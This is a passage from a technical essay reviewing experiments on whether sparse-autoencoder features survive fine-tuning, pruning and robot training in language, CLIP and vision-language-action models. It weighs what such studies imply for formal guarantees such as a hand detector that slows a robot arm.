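Early experiments in 2024 found good transfer at the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. On Mistral's chat model, the SAE trained on the base model added 0.10 to the loss, and one trained on the chat model added 0.08. The gap in explained variation was wider, with 60.9% for the base SAE and 69.2% for the chat SAE. These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually long vectors, which the SAEs failed to reconstruct and which caused further errors downstream. The base SAE also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual. The size of the weight change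 might be an easily measured warning sign, but one failure isn't enough to set a threshold.

Lieberum and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They found that the base SAEs added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, but again had a higher FVU. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next word, which would raise FVU but barely affect the loss. If that is right, added loss is a poor guide to safety, because a feature that hardly matters to the average prediction could still determine whether the model complies with a dangerous request.

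He et al. tested SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B on the chat version of the model, using 4,000 conversations. The SAEs transferred at every layer but the last. At layer 15, one SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the chat model's. They warn against concluding that the SAE fits the chat model better, since its errors may raise the loss less on conversations.

The deepest layer was also the exception in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the gaps over several steps. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that base and chat SAEs performed almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but at layer 27 the base SAE added much more loss than the chat SAE.

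It is hard to say what this pattern implies for image encoders, because the vectors that PaliGemma passes to its language model come from the last layer of the encoder but an early stage of the whole system. We cannot tell from experiments on language models alone which position matters more.

None of these four experiments tests the identity condition. A proof that relied on the old SAE would need to bound both the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat x\|$ and how far fine-tuning moved each relevant activation, for every input in the stated set $X$.

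### What a good average can hide

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can summarise this behaviour as a refusal direction, the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE for base Gemma-2-2B could reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction was 0.86, and it rose to 0.98 after they trained the SAE further on conversations. Squaring the cosines shows that the SAE missed 26% of the direction's squared length before this extra training and 4% after it.

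The usual measure made the two SAEs look almost equal. Yeo and colleagues report recovered loss,

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ is the intact model's loss, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the SAE inserted, and $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the layer's vectors to zero. On the model's own replies, the scores at layer 15 were 0.98 and 1.00. But zeroing a layer does so much damage that nearly any reconstruction scores well against it. In absolute terms, the base SAE raised the loss from 0.299 to 0.445, and the retrained one raised it to 0.321, so the base SAE added almost seven times as much. On harmful requests, inserting the base SAE actually *lowered* the loss, from 5.646 to 5.365. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has preserved the vectors.

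This experiment tests whether the old features can express something that matters after fine-tuning, not whether they kept their meaning. For a proof about refusal, it would be enough to bound the error along one direction $v$, so that $|v \cdot (x - \hat x)| \le t$ for every request in $X$. This is easier than bounding the whole error, but an average cosine doesn't establish it.

A dictionary can lose a rare feature with little effect on FVU. Suppose a feature for hands is active in 1% of images and accounts for 5% of the variation in those images. If fine-tuning moved it entirely outside the dictionary, FVU would rise by only about 0.0005, for example from 0.2200 to 0.2205.

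Compressed models show that how well features fit can be a poor guide to whether a model still works. Pruning compresses a model by setting a share of its weights to zero, so that it takes less computation to run. The Wanda method prunes weights that are small or that receive weak inputs. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the original models worked nearly as well on the pruned models as new ones did, so the researchers saw reason to reuse them and save the computation of retraining.

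Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, ran a similar test on Gemma 3 1B. After they removed half the weights, the original SAE's FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, while the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose from 64 to 34,020. They conclude that practitioners can keep their old SAEs at this level of pruning. I would conclude instead that, for this model, FVU hardly changes even when the model can no longer predict text.

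They also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and looked for features whose directions matched the old ones. Rare features matched much more often than the argument above might suggest. With half the weights of Gemma 3 1B removed, 65% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 0.6% of the most common fifth. This is encouraging for work on rare safety features, but matching directions is an unreliable way to track a feature. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features by this test, so a missing match may come from the SAE's training rather than a change in the model.

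A match also did not show that a feature was important. When Borobia and colleagues switched off features one at a time, the best-matched features affected the output about as much as the worst-matched ones, with average effects of 0.695 and 0.696 in unpruned Gemma 3 1B. A direction can survive while its role in the model changes. The tests on pruned models check the old dictionary and its directions, but they don't establish the identity condition. A proof would need to limit how much the feature's activation changes on every input, and would need a separate argument about how later layers use it.

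### Comparing two models directly

Model diffing compares the insides of two models to find what training changed. One tool is the crosscoder, which the earlier work on proofs used to describe several layers of one network. Here it reads the vectors from both models for the same input and learns features with one activation and two directions:

$$x^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, n_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad x^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, n_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

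If $n_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these "chat-only" features were artefacts of the training method. Training the original crosscoder applies a penalty of $f_j\,(\|n_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|n_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to each feature. If both models represent the same concept with a direction of length 1, the penalty is $2f_j$ for a single shared feature and the same total, $f_j + f_j$, for two separate features, one for each model. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and someone reading the results could mistake the chat model's separate feature for a new concept. The penalty can also shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model represents the concept.

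A variant called BatchTopK largely avoids these artefacts. It limits how many features can be active across a batch of inputs, so a shared feature counts once towards that limit and a concept split into two features counts twice.

A crosscoder compares the two models on the same input, so it comes closer to testing the identity condition than the standard experiment does. But each feature has the same activation in both models, so if a hand feature stopped responding to gloved hands after fine-tuning, the change could appear only in other features or in the reconstruction error. If the two models' errors were at most $e_{\text{base}}$ and $e_{\text{chat}}$ for every input in $X$, the change that the crosscoder describes would be within $e_{\text{base}} + e_{\text{chat}}$ of the true change in the vector. Such limits would make a crosscoder useful in a proof, but training reduces only the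 average error.

Another method, stage-wise diffing, starts with an SAE for the original model, trains it further on the new model's vectors and measures how far each feature's direction turns. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) used it to study how a language model learns to use images. They applied it to LLaVA-More, which joins a CLIP encoder to Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the SAEs in *Llama Scope*. They selected features that responded to images and were among the quarter that had turned most.

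About 5% of features passed. This figure depends partly on the cut-off of a quarter, so it doesn't measure how much of the model changed. Some of the turning may also come from training the SAE on a new kind of data.

Some of the selected features responded to spatial relations. To exclude features that only reacted to words such as "left", Naghashyar and colleagues replaced the questions with a neutral request to describe where objects were, and kept the features that still responded. Removing one such feature at layer 7 lowered accuracy on questions about "above" by 15.5 points, but lowered accuracy on general yes-or-no questions by only 0.1 points. Removing random features from the same layer lowered accuracy on the spatial questions by 0.9 points.

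These features belong to the language model, so the study doesn't test whether CLIP stayed the same. It shows that the language model reading CLIP's vectors can acquire new features during multimodal training. This can happen even if the encoder is frozen, so a use condition established before that training would need checking again. A proof would need a limit on how much the language model's response changed for every encoder vector in the set $Z$ that the proof covers.

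### Adapted versions of CLIP

Two studies examine CLIP itself. One, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), compares the original encoder with one adapted by MaPLe, which adds a few learned tokens to CLIP's image and text encoders and leaves the original weights fixed. The study uses an SAE to identify concepts in individual image patches. The concepts' activations changed only slightly after adaptation, and concepts already present in CLIP could account for most of the improvement on the new tasks. Adaptation mainly changed which concepts counted towards which classes. For example, a "spots" feature might still respond to spots but count more towards "leopard".

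This is more encouraging for claims about what a feature responds to than for claims about its effect on the output. Fixed weights don't guarantee the identity condition, because the learned tokens mix with the patch tokens through self-attention, so the same image can produce different vectors before and after adaptation. Comparing activations before and after adaptation tests this condition only on sample images. A proof would need to establish the largest change that the learned tokens could cause in the relevant activation for any image in $X$.

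Changing CLIP's weights can do much more damage to an old dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the original CLIP and applied it to versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the table of results, "shifted accuracy" is the average accuracy over four harder or unusual test sets, including sketches.

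| Version of CLIP | FVU of the old SAE | Share of old features kept | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weights averaged with the original | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on the change in vectors | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Fine-tuning through SAE features | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

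The accuracies in the second and third rows come from earlier papers, which may not have tested exactly the models whose features Morelli and colleagues measured.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE reconstructed the vectors less accurately than if it had always output the average vector. Rotating all the vectors could cause such a failure without changing the system's behaviour. Morelli and colleagues also report CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. A rotation alone would have left CKA at 1, but it fell to 0.40, so fine-tuning had done much more than rotate the vectors. This is the clearest failure of the identity condition in any of these experiments.

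The difference from chat models may come from the SAE's position in the network. It was trained on CLIP's final summary vector, immediately before the new classifier, and the base SAEs for Llama and Dream also failed near the output. Many VLMs use patch tokens instead of the summary vector, so this result doesn't show whether an SAE for LLaVA would also fail.

### Limiting the change during fine-tuning

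The fourth row of the table comes from fine-tuning with an added penalty on the average of $\|\Delta(x)\|^2$, where $\Delta(x)$ is the difference between the new and old vectors for image $x$. The identity condition concerns the same difference, so this average is much more relevant to it than FVU is.

The earlier hand detector, for example, still works if every hand in $X$ originally scored at least 5 and $\|\Delta(x)\| \le 0.5$ for every image of a hand. An average can support a weaker, probabilistic claim. If the average of $\|\Delta(x)\|^2$ is $m$, Markov's inequality gives

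$$\Pr\big[\|\Delta(x)\| > 0.5\big] \;\le\; \frac{m}{0.25}.$$

An average of 0.0025 would limit the share of images that break the condition to 1%. Limiting it to one in 100,000 would require an average of 0.0000025. The average must also be taken over images of hands, because if only 1% of the test images show hands, all of those could break the condition within the 1% limit.

The penalty kept the vectors very similar, with a CKA of 1.00, but a third of the old features were no longer active. The SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each image, so a small change can probably push one feature below the cut-off and bring in another. A contract that requires a score to exceed a threshold by some margin is therefore safer than one that depends on which features the SAE keeps.

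Morelli and colleagues propose a more selective method, SAE-FT, which gives the last row of the table. Let $\Delta s$ be the change in the SAE's activations and $W_d$ the matrix that turns activations back into a vector. The method adds a penalty on

$$\|\Delta(x) - W_d\,\Delta s(x)\|^2,$$

which is the part of the change that the old features cannot express. A second penalty discourages features that were inactive for the same image in the original model. Training can still make active features stronger or weaker at no cost.

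An analyst can then interpret the result of fine-tuning using the old features. The original CLIP mistook one picture of a pirate ship for a schooner because its "schooner" feature was stronger than its "pirate ship" feature. SAE-FT kept both features but made "pirate ship" the stronger one. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-FT did little better than the simple penalty on most benchmarks. The difference was larger on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs that the original CLIP handles badly, where SAE-FT scored 38.1 on shifted data and the simple penalty scored 34.7.

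Fine-tuning can break a contract even when the changes it makes are readable. If it reduced a hand feature's activation from 5 to 3, SAE-FT would not penalize the reduction itself, and the robot's arm would not slow down. A developer who knew about the contract could add a penalty for activations of that feature below 5 on training images of hands. This would make violations less likely but would not rule them out on images absent from training.

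Morelli and colleagues test the identity condition by comparing the old and new encoders on the same images, but their measurements are averages over a test set. For a small network, a verifier like the one in *REaaS* might be able to run both encoders over a region of images and prove a limit on $\|\Delta(x)\|$. For an encoder the size of SigLIP, the easiest way to get such a limit is to freeze the encoder and add nothing to it, which makes $\Delta(x)$ zero.

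## Experiments on robot training and the cost of freezing the encoder

A frozen encoder satisfies the identity condition exactly, but training on robot data changed the encoders in OpenVLA and π0.5. Their developers allowed this because a policy often performs much better when its encoder can adapt. However, training on robot movements can also destroy abilities that the original model had.

### What OpenVLA lost and what it kept

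Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it was built from. In their simulated test, OpenVLA must place a carrot on one of several boards with different symbols, following an instruction such as "Put the object on the star." The carrot is always easy to grasp, so failures should mostly reflect poor recognition. Prismatic can't control an arm, so the researchers show it the opening image and ask whether the named board is there and where.

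The table gives success rates. The last column is for OpenVLA after further training with teacher alignment, a remedy explained below.

| Category | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% | 29% |
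| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Colours | 69% | 69% | 82% |

OpenVLA scored 19 to 38 points lower than Prismatic in five categories. The drop for odd and even numbers is within the margin of error, and Prismatic was already poor at laundry symbols. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA could still recognise colours because colour appears in robot data and helps the robot choose a movement, whereas weather icons don't.

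The two models were tested differently, so some of the gap could come from OpenVLA recognising a symbol but failing to act on it. But the models scored equally on colour, which makes it less likely that the carrot test is simply harder.

The other quantitative evidence comes from a linear probe that sorts photographs into 100 classes using the model's visual tokens. It scored 79.9% on OpenVLA as released and 77.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on 1,400 demonstrations of a new task, a modest loss. The comparison leaves out Prismatic, so it doesn't measure the loss from the original robot training.

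The paper's claim of "representation collapse" rests on weaker evidence. Kachaev and colleagues used t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a page, to plot vectors for cups, bottles and knives. The three groups were separate in Prismatic and overlapped in OpenVLA. But t-SNE distorts distances, and they call the plots "illustrative only" in their appendix. The vectors also come from the language model's middle layers, at the word that names the object, so they provide little evidence about SigLIP or DINOv2. The paper's attention maps, in which OpenVLA attends to the wrong parts of an image, are also examples rather than measurements.

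Haihao Lin, Xiangsheng Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FIBERTUNE*, offer an explanation for such losses. Let $r$ be the average of the policy's visual tokens at some layer, and let $h$ be the rest of the policy. For a small change $\Delta r$,

$$h(r + \Delta r) \approx h(r) + J\,\Delta r,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each number in $r$. If $J\,\Delta r = 0$, the robot moves as before and the training loss stays the same. A policy that outputs seven numbers from a vector of 4,096 has at least 4,089 such directions for any one image. Other images constrain other directions, but a distinction that never affects the demonstrated movements may have no protection at all. The loss doesn't actively remove it, but weight updates made for other reasons can damage it, and nothing in the training repairs the damage.

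This weakens a claim about hands, because a hand feature is more like a weather icon than a colour if the demonstrations rarely show people.

### Memorized features in π0.5

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, looked for signs of memorization in π0.5. At four of the 18 layers in its language backbone, they averaged all the image and text tokens at each moment into one vector and trained SAEs on the results. One version of the model had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with only about 20 scenes, and another on DROID, which contains real footage from many places. The researchers' sample of 2,000 DROID episodes included 1,545 different instructions.

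The researchers call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different episodes. A memorized feature is typically active throughout one episode, or a few that share a scene. For each dataset, they labelled 15 features of each kind by hand and fitted a classifier to these labels. It classified 97.4% of the backbone's features as memorized after LIBERO training and 89.2% after DROID training. For OpenVLA, fine-tuned on part of LIBERO, the figure was 99.6%.

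How much do these percentages depend on the classifier? For LIBERO, its score is

$$-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell,$$

and a positive score means that the feature is more likely general than memorized. Here $o$ is how many times the feature switches on in an episode where it appears, $c$ is the share of episodes where it appears, $a$ is its typical peak activation, and $\ell$ is the share of the episode for which it stays on.

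If a feature switches on exactly once in every episode, then $o = c = 1$, and the score is negative unless the peak activation is close to 1 or higher. One feature, which seems to represent the robot's starting position, appears in 73% of LIBERO episodes with a peak of only 0.037. Swann and colleagues consider it general, but the classifier gives it only a 27% chance of being general. They conclude that their method probably undercounts general features.

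The DROID classifier has different coefficients. Given the same four numbers for the starting-position feature, it would output a 64% chance. So part of the difference between 97.4% and 89.2% may come from using two classifiers, though a more varied dataset could well produce more general features too.

The percentages also don't show how much memorization robot training caused, because Swann and colleagues didn't apply the classifier to PaliGemma before that training. They trained an SAE on the original SigLIP and found a denser pattern of activity, without the bursts at grasps and placements. But they show this for only one episode and compare SigLIP with later layers of π0.5, so the difference could come from the layer instead of the training.

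Steering gave clearer results for two general features. The researchers steered a simulated robot by adding a feature's direction to every token from the tenth time step onwards. One feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. When the researchers raised this feature, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up in all three tasks they tried. The other feature is normally active while the robot carries something. When they raised it, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way.

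These results show that the two directions can affect behaviour, but Swann and colleagues don't report how often the effect occurs over repeated trials. They also found that many features with a clear pattern of activity had little or no predictable effect when steered. In a separate test with random features, steering the output of the backbone's last layer didn't move the arm at all, probably because the action expert uses keys and values computed inside each layer, so nothing uses the last layer's output. A feature found in that output would fail the interface condition.

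### How much freezing costs

Freezing the encoder would avoid some of this damage. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang and colleagues turned several VLMs into robot policies, once with every weight trainable and once with the image encoder frozen. They tested the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator modelled on real robot scenes, with 24 attempts at each of four tasks.

Chen, Yang and colleagues made the same comparison in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (October 2026), using a policy with only 49 million weights. The policy has no VLM and processes images with a small DINOv2 encoder. Kachaev and colleagues also tried freezing when they fine-tuned OpenVLA. The table gives the average over their 13 test conditions.

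| Study | Model | Test | Encoder trained | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | SimplerEnv | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | SimplerEnv | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PaliGemma | SimplerEnv | 55.3% | 13.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 4B | SimplerEnv | 56.3% | 27.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Small DINOv2 policy | LIBERO | 97.0% | 77.2% |
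| Kachaev and colleagues | OpenVLA | Variations on SimplerEnv | 53.6% | 2.5% |

Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 attempts and has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so chance can't explain drops of 21 to 42 points. The smaller number of trainable weights can't explain them either. With its encoder frozen, the 7B model still had 7.6 billion trainable weights, twice as many as the fully trained 3B model, but did much worse. Freezing the word embeddings instead of the encoder changed the success rate by 3 points or less.

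Chen and colleagues also trained an encoder from random weights along with the policy, and it reached 78.1%. The frozen DINOv2 did no better on this test. When they trained a probe to predict the robot's next movements from the policy's visual tokens, $R^2$ was 0.24 with the frozen encoder and 0.81 with the trained one. The probe reads the tokens after a trained module has compressed them from 256 to 48 per camera, so some of the missing information may have been lost in that compression. LIBERO tests policies on situations similar to the training demonstrations, which may favour adaptation over broad prior knowledge.

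A possible explanation is that images which call for similar movements aren't close together in the original encoder's output. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, measure this by finding each robot episode's nearest neighbours in the model's image and text features and its nearest neighbours in the robot's motion, then scoring how much the two sets overlap. They used Zhang and colleagues' recipe to train one policy with the encoder frozen and one with it unfrozen. In relative terms, the frozen policy's overlap score was 41% lower and its success rate was 40% lower. This fits the explanation, but comparing two policies isn't enough to show that the lower overlap caused the lower success rate.

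### When freezing did little harm

Not every study finds that freezing the encoder greatly reduces performance. *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing the image encoders "generally improves performance" in models of the OpenVLA family, while freezing the language model severely reduces it. It still advises against relying on freezing alone, which can hurt performance in unfamiliar settings.

This is hard to reconcile with the collapse to 2.5% that Kachaev and colleagues found in OpenVLA. They attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the fixed features and the changing action components, and cite *VLA-Adapter* (2025) for the same failure. But *VLA-Adapter* froze the whole VLM, and it attributes OpenVLA-OFT's failure to the placeholder tokens from which that model predicts movements. These tokens start at zero and can't be trained when the VLM is frozen. The paper's own model uses new, trainable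 query tokens and works with the same kind of frozen backbone. Since a failure after freezing can come from the parts around the encoder, a single frozen baseline is weak evidence about the encoder itself.

It also matters when the encoder is frozen. *FAVR* (2026) reports 97.4% success on LIBERO for a frozen π0.5, and 98.6% after training an add-on with 2.2 million weights. But this π0.5 had learned from robot data before it was frozen, so the result doesn't show that the original SigLIP encoder would have been good enough.

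Fine-tuning can also make an encoder worse. Singh, Pooranakumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1*, froze a general image encoder because training it on robot video had degraded it without adding anything useful for robots. They were building a representation of the robot's state, not a policy, so they didn't face the same trade-off. A probe on the frozen features could barely estimate the force on the robot's hand, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.10 on every robot tested. This is probably because a single image contains little information about force, which fine-tuning can't change.

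*Dejavu* (2025), which adds a small correction module to a fixed policy, gives builders another reason to freeze the encoder. It argues that once the backbone drifts, it is difficult to guarantee reproducible behaviour across deployments. A similar concern underlies the identity condition. But most of the direct comparisons above favour training the encoder, and customers won't accept a robot that performs much worse just because its encoder has been studied. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get most of the benefit of training with less damage to the encoder.

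### Aligning features to a frozen teacher

Kachaev and colleagues let the whole model train but penalise it for losing touch with a second, frozen encoder, the teacher. Each training image goes through both networks. The teacher, C-RADIOv3, outputs a vector $z_j$ for each of $k$ patches. The policy's own visual tokens $h_j$ come from layer 16 of its language model, and a small fixed network $P$ converts them to the teacher's vector length. Training then minimises

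$$L_{\text{action}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(P(h_j), z_j\big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. Keeping $P$ fixed gave better results than training it, probably because a trainable $P$ could learn to imitate the teacher while the policy's features stayed as they were.

Average success across the 13 conditions rose from 53.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 60.1%. The photograph probe rose to 82.1%, above its score on the released OpenVLA. But the categories that OpenVLA had lost mostly stayed lost. Shapes improved by 8 points and public information signs by 6, while arrows, traffic signs and weather icons didn't recover.

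The penalty doesn't bound drift, for two reasons. First, it averages over patches, and a distant hand might cover only two of the 256. If the policy's features for those two went from a perfect match to the exact opposite of the teacher's, the average cosine would fall by only $2 \times 2/256 \approx 0.016$. Second, $P$ converts vectors of 4,096 numbers to vectors of 768, so around any point there are at least 3,328 independent directions in which the policy's features can change without affecting $P$'s output, to first order. Even a perfect score wouldn't limit those changes.

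The teacher, C-RADIOv3, is also a different encoder from the ones inside OpenVLA, so staying close to it doesn't preserve a particular direction found in SigLIP. A team that wanted to preserve a claim about that direction could use the original SigLIP as the teacher and compare its outputs directly with those of the encoder being trained. Kachaev and colleagues found that aligning OpenVLA's encoder to the teacher worked less well than aligning the language model's middle layers, and they infer that most of the damage occurs in those layers. If so, preserving the encoder alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

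*FIBERTUNE* applies the penalty more selectively. During training, a linear probe learns which directions in the visual tokens predict the robot's movements. The method removes those directions and aligns what remains with the teacher, so the features needed for control can change freely. A second term encourages the remaining variation to spread over many directions. On CALVIN, a simulated test in which the robot follows five instructions in a row, the method raised the rate at which an already adapted π0.5 completed all five from 61.4% to 72.1%. On LIBERO, the same model gained just over one point. With a real arm, successes rose from 93 to 100 out of 128, a difference small enough to be chance.

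The remaining features did become more like the teacher's. In the CALVIN experiment, CKA, the similarity score that ignores rotations, rose from 0.20 to 0.47. But this is still an average, and well below 1. Also, if the workbench robot's demonstrations teach its arm to slow near hands, the hand signal predicts movement, so *FIBERTUNE* may leave it among the directions that are free to change, and the contract needs a limit on change in those directions.

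### Knowledge insulation and smaller updates

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* controls which training signals reach the VLM. Let $\theta$ be the VLM's weights, including the image encoder's, and $\phi$ the action expert's. The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{tokens}}(\theta) + L_{\text{expert}}\big(\phi, \text{stop}(\theta)\big).$$

On the forward pass, the expert reads the VLM's keys and values as usual. On the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, "stop" treats those keys and values as constants, so the expert's errors change $\phi$ but not $\theta$. The VLM learns only from predicting tokens, which include coded robot movements and, in some versions, answers to ordinary questions about images.

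In tests with instructions worded like everyday speech, robots trained this way followed the instructions better than π0 did, and better than a version trained jointly without the block or the ordinary image questions. On a table-clearing task, an earlier model called π0-FAST also followed instructions well but took twice as long. Swann and colleagues saw an effect inside π0.5, which they call subtle and want tested more rigorously. The median feature's estimated chance of being general was 0.206 with insulation, compared with 0.179 to 0.190 at various points in training without it.

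Nothing limits how far $L_{\text{tokens}}$ moves the encoder, though, so insulation can't replace a measurement of the encoder after training.

Another common precaution is LoRA, which keeps a layer's original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable correction $BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with far fewer weights. Weifeng Lin, Siyuan Huang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train VLMs on questions about robot scenes before turning them into policies, in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*. LoRA gave a more reliable starting point than training every weight. They take this as a sign that large changes damage something useful. Policies trained without any pretrained VLM scored more than 20 points lower on all three benchmarks.

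LoRA restricts the form of the correction but not its size. Even if $BA$ has rank one, and so can change the layer's output along only one direction, that change can be arbitrarily large. Kachaev and colleagues used LoRA in all their fine-tuning, including the run in which the photograph probe lost 2.4 points. After training, an engineer could calculate the size of every correction and bound how far the final vectors might move, but for a deep encoder the bound would be loose because, like a product of Lipschitz constants, it multiplies the worst cases of successive layers.

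### One frozen encoder and one that can learn

Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, keep a frozen encoder and a trainable one side by side. If a model has a single encoder, they copy it and freeze one of the copies. If it already has two, as OpenVLA does, they freeze one and train the other. The policy receives both outputs joined together:

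$$z(x) = \big[\,E_{\text{frozen}}(x),\; E_{\text{trained}}(x)\,\big].$$

According to Swann and colleagues, this made policies more robust to visual changes and better at generalising to new instructions. The full method also involved training on robot and vision-language data together and writing movements as strings of digits, so the frozen encoder may account for only part of the improvement. In OpenVLA-type models, it seems to matter which encoder is frozen. *MAPS* found that performance in unfamiliar conditions was about 5% better with DINOv2 frozen than with SigLIP frozen.

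This design does give a bound on drift, which is zero for the frozen half of $z(x)$. The trained half has no such limit.

The difficulty moves to the use condition. If the next layer is a matrix with one block for each encoder, it computes

$$W_{\text{frozen}}\,E_{\text{frozen}}(x) + W_{\text{trained}}\,E_{\text{trained}}(x).$$

Training could shrink $W_{\text{frozen}}$ almost to zero. The studied features would still be there, perfectly preserved, and the policy would ignore them.

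A hand detector avoids this difficulty if it reads only the frozen half and connects to the brakes through ordinary code. Its score on any image is then the same as in the original study, however the policy trains. A builder could also train the policy's own encoder without restriction and run an untouched copy of SigLIP just for the detector, though this would mean running another 400 million weights on each image. So the conflict between adapting and freezing is serious for guarantees that depend on the policy's own perception, but much less so for a separate monitor.

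### Training for control before freezing

Zhang and colleagues tried changing the encoder before freezing it. They converted the movements in BridgeV2, a collection of real robot recordings, into tokens and trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict these tokens from the images. They then froze the image encoder and trained the policy.

This raised success in SimplerEnv from 27.6% to 45.7%. When the encoder was also frozen in the first stage, so that only the language model learned from the recordings, success was 28.0%. The improvement therefore depended on changing the encoder. Since all the BridgeV2 images are real, the result also suggests that the original encoder lacked something control requires, not just familiarity with simulated images.

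A policy whose encoder stayed trainable throughout scored 56.3%, or 59.4% with the extra first stage. The two-stage method recovered 18 of the 29 percentage points lost by freezing. The remaining gap of about 11 points is uncertain because each score comes from only 96 attempts.

Nothing limits how far the first stage moves the encoder from the released version, so earlier studies of that version may no longer apply. But the encoder stops changing after the first stage. If researchers study it at that point, their findings about its output hold for every policy that uses it unchanged. A supplier could train an encoder for control once, publish it and have it studied. Builders could then use it unchanged, accepting some loss of performance to keep the study valid.

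This plan needs one adapted encoder to suit many robots, but Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of arm. Results from Singh and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. They trained one small module on top of their frozen image encoder, using data from four different robots. The module read each robot's state from images as well as a module trained for that robot alone, while the specialised modules failed on the other robots. However, reading a robot's state is easier than controlling it, and all four robots had contributed training data.

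## Intervention experiments in assembled systems

Even if a system uses a published encoder unchanged, the rest of the system may not respond predictably to the encoder's features. Researchers can test this by steering features inside the whole system.

LLaVA suits such a test because its CLIP encoder keeps its original weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes steering with an SAE trained on patch tokens from layer 22 of CLIP, the same tokens that LLaVA passes through its connector to the language model. The identity condition therefore holds, and so does the interface condition, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. This leaves mainly the use condition to test.

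### Changing CLIP's features inside LLaVA

The researchers pass every patch token through the SAE, set one feature to a chosen value on all of them, and send the rebuilt vectors to the rest of LLaVA. In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem began to mention attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. Given a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the board and the strawberries.

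In a larger test, they showed LLaVA the white image, asked what it contained, and allowed a one-word answer. They repeated this for 1,000 features, setting each in turn to 100. CLIP then scored how similar each answer was to the 16 images that activate the feature most. The average score rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. For comparison, photographs paired with random class names scored 0.185, and photographs paired with their correct names scored 0.283. The rise therefore covered

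$$\frac{0.259-0.212}{0.283-0.185} \approx 48\%$$

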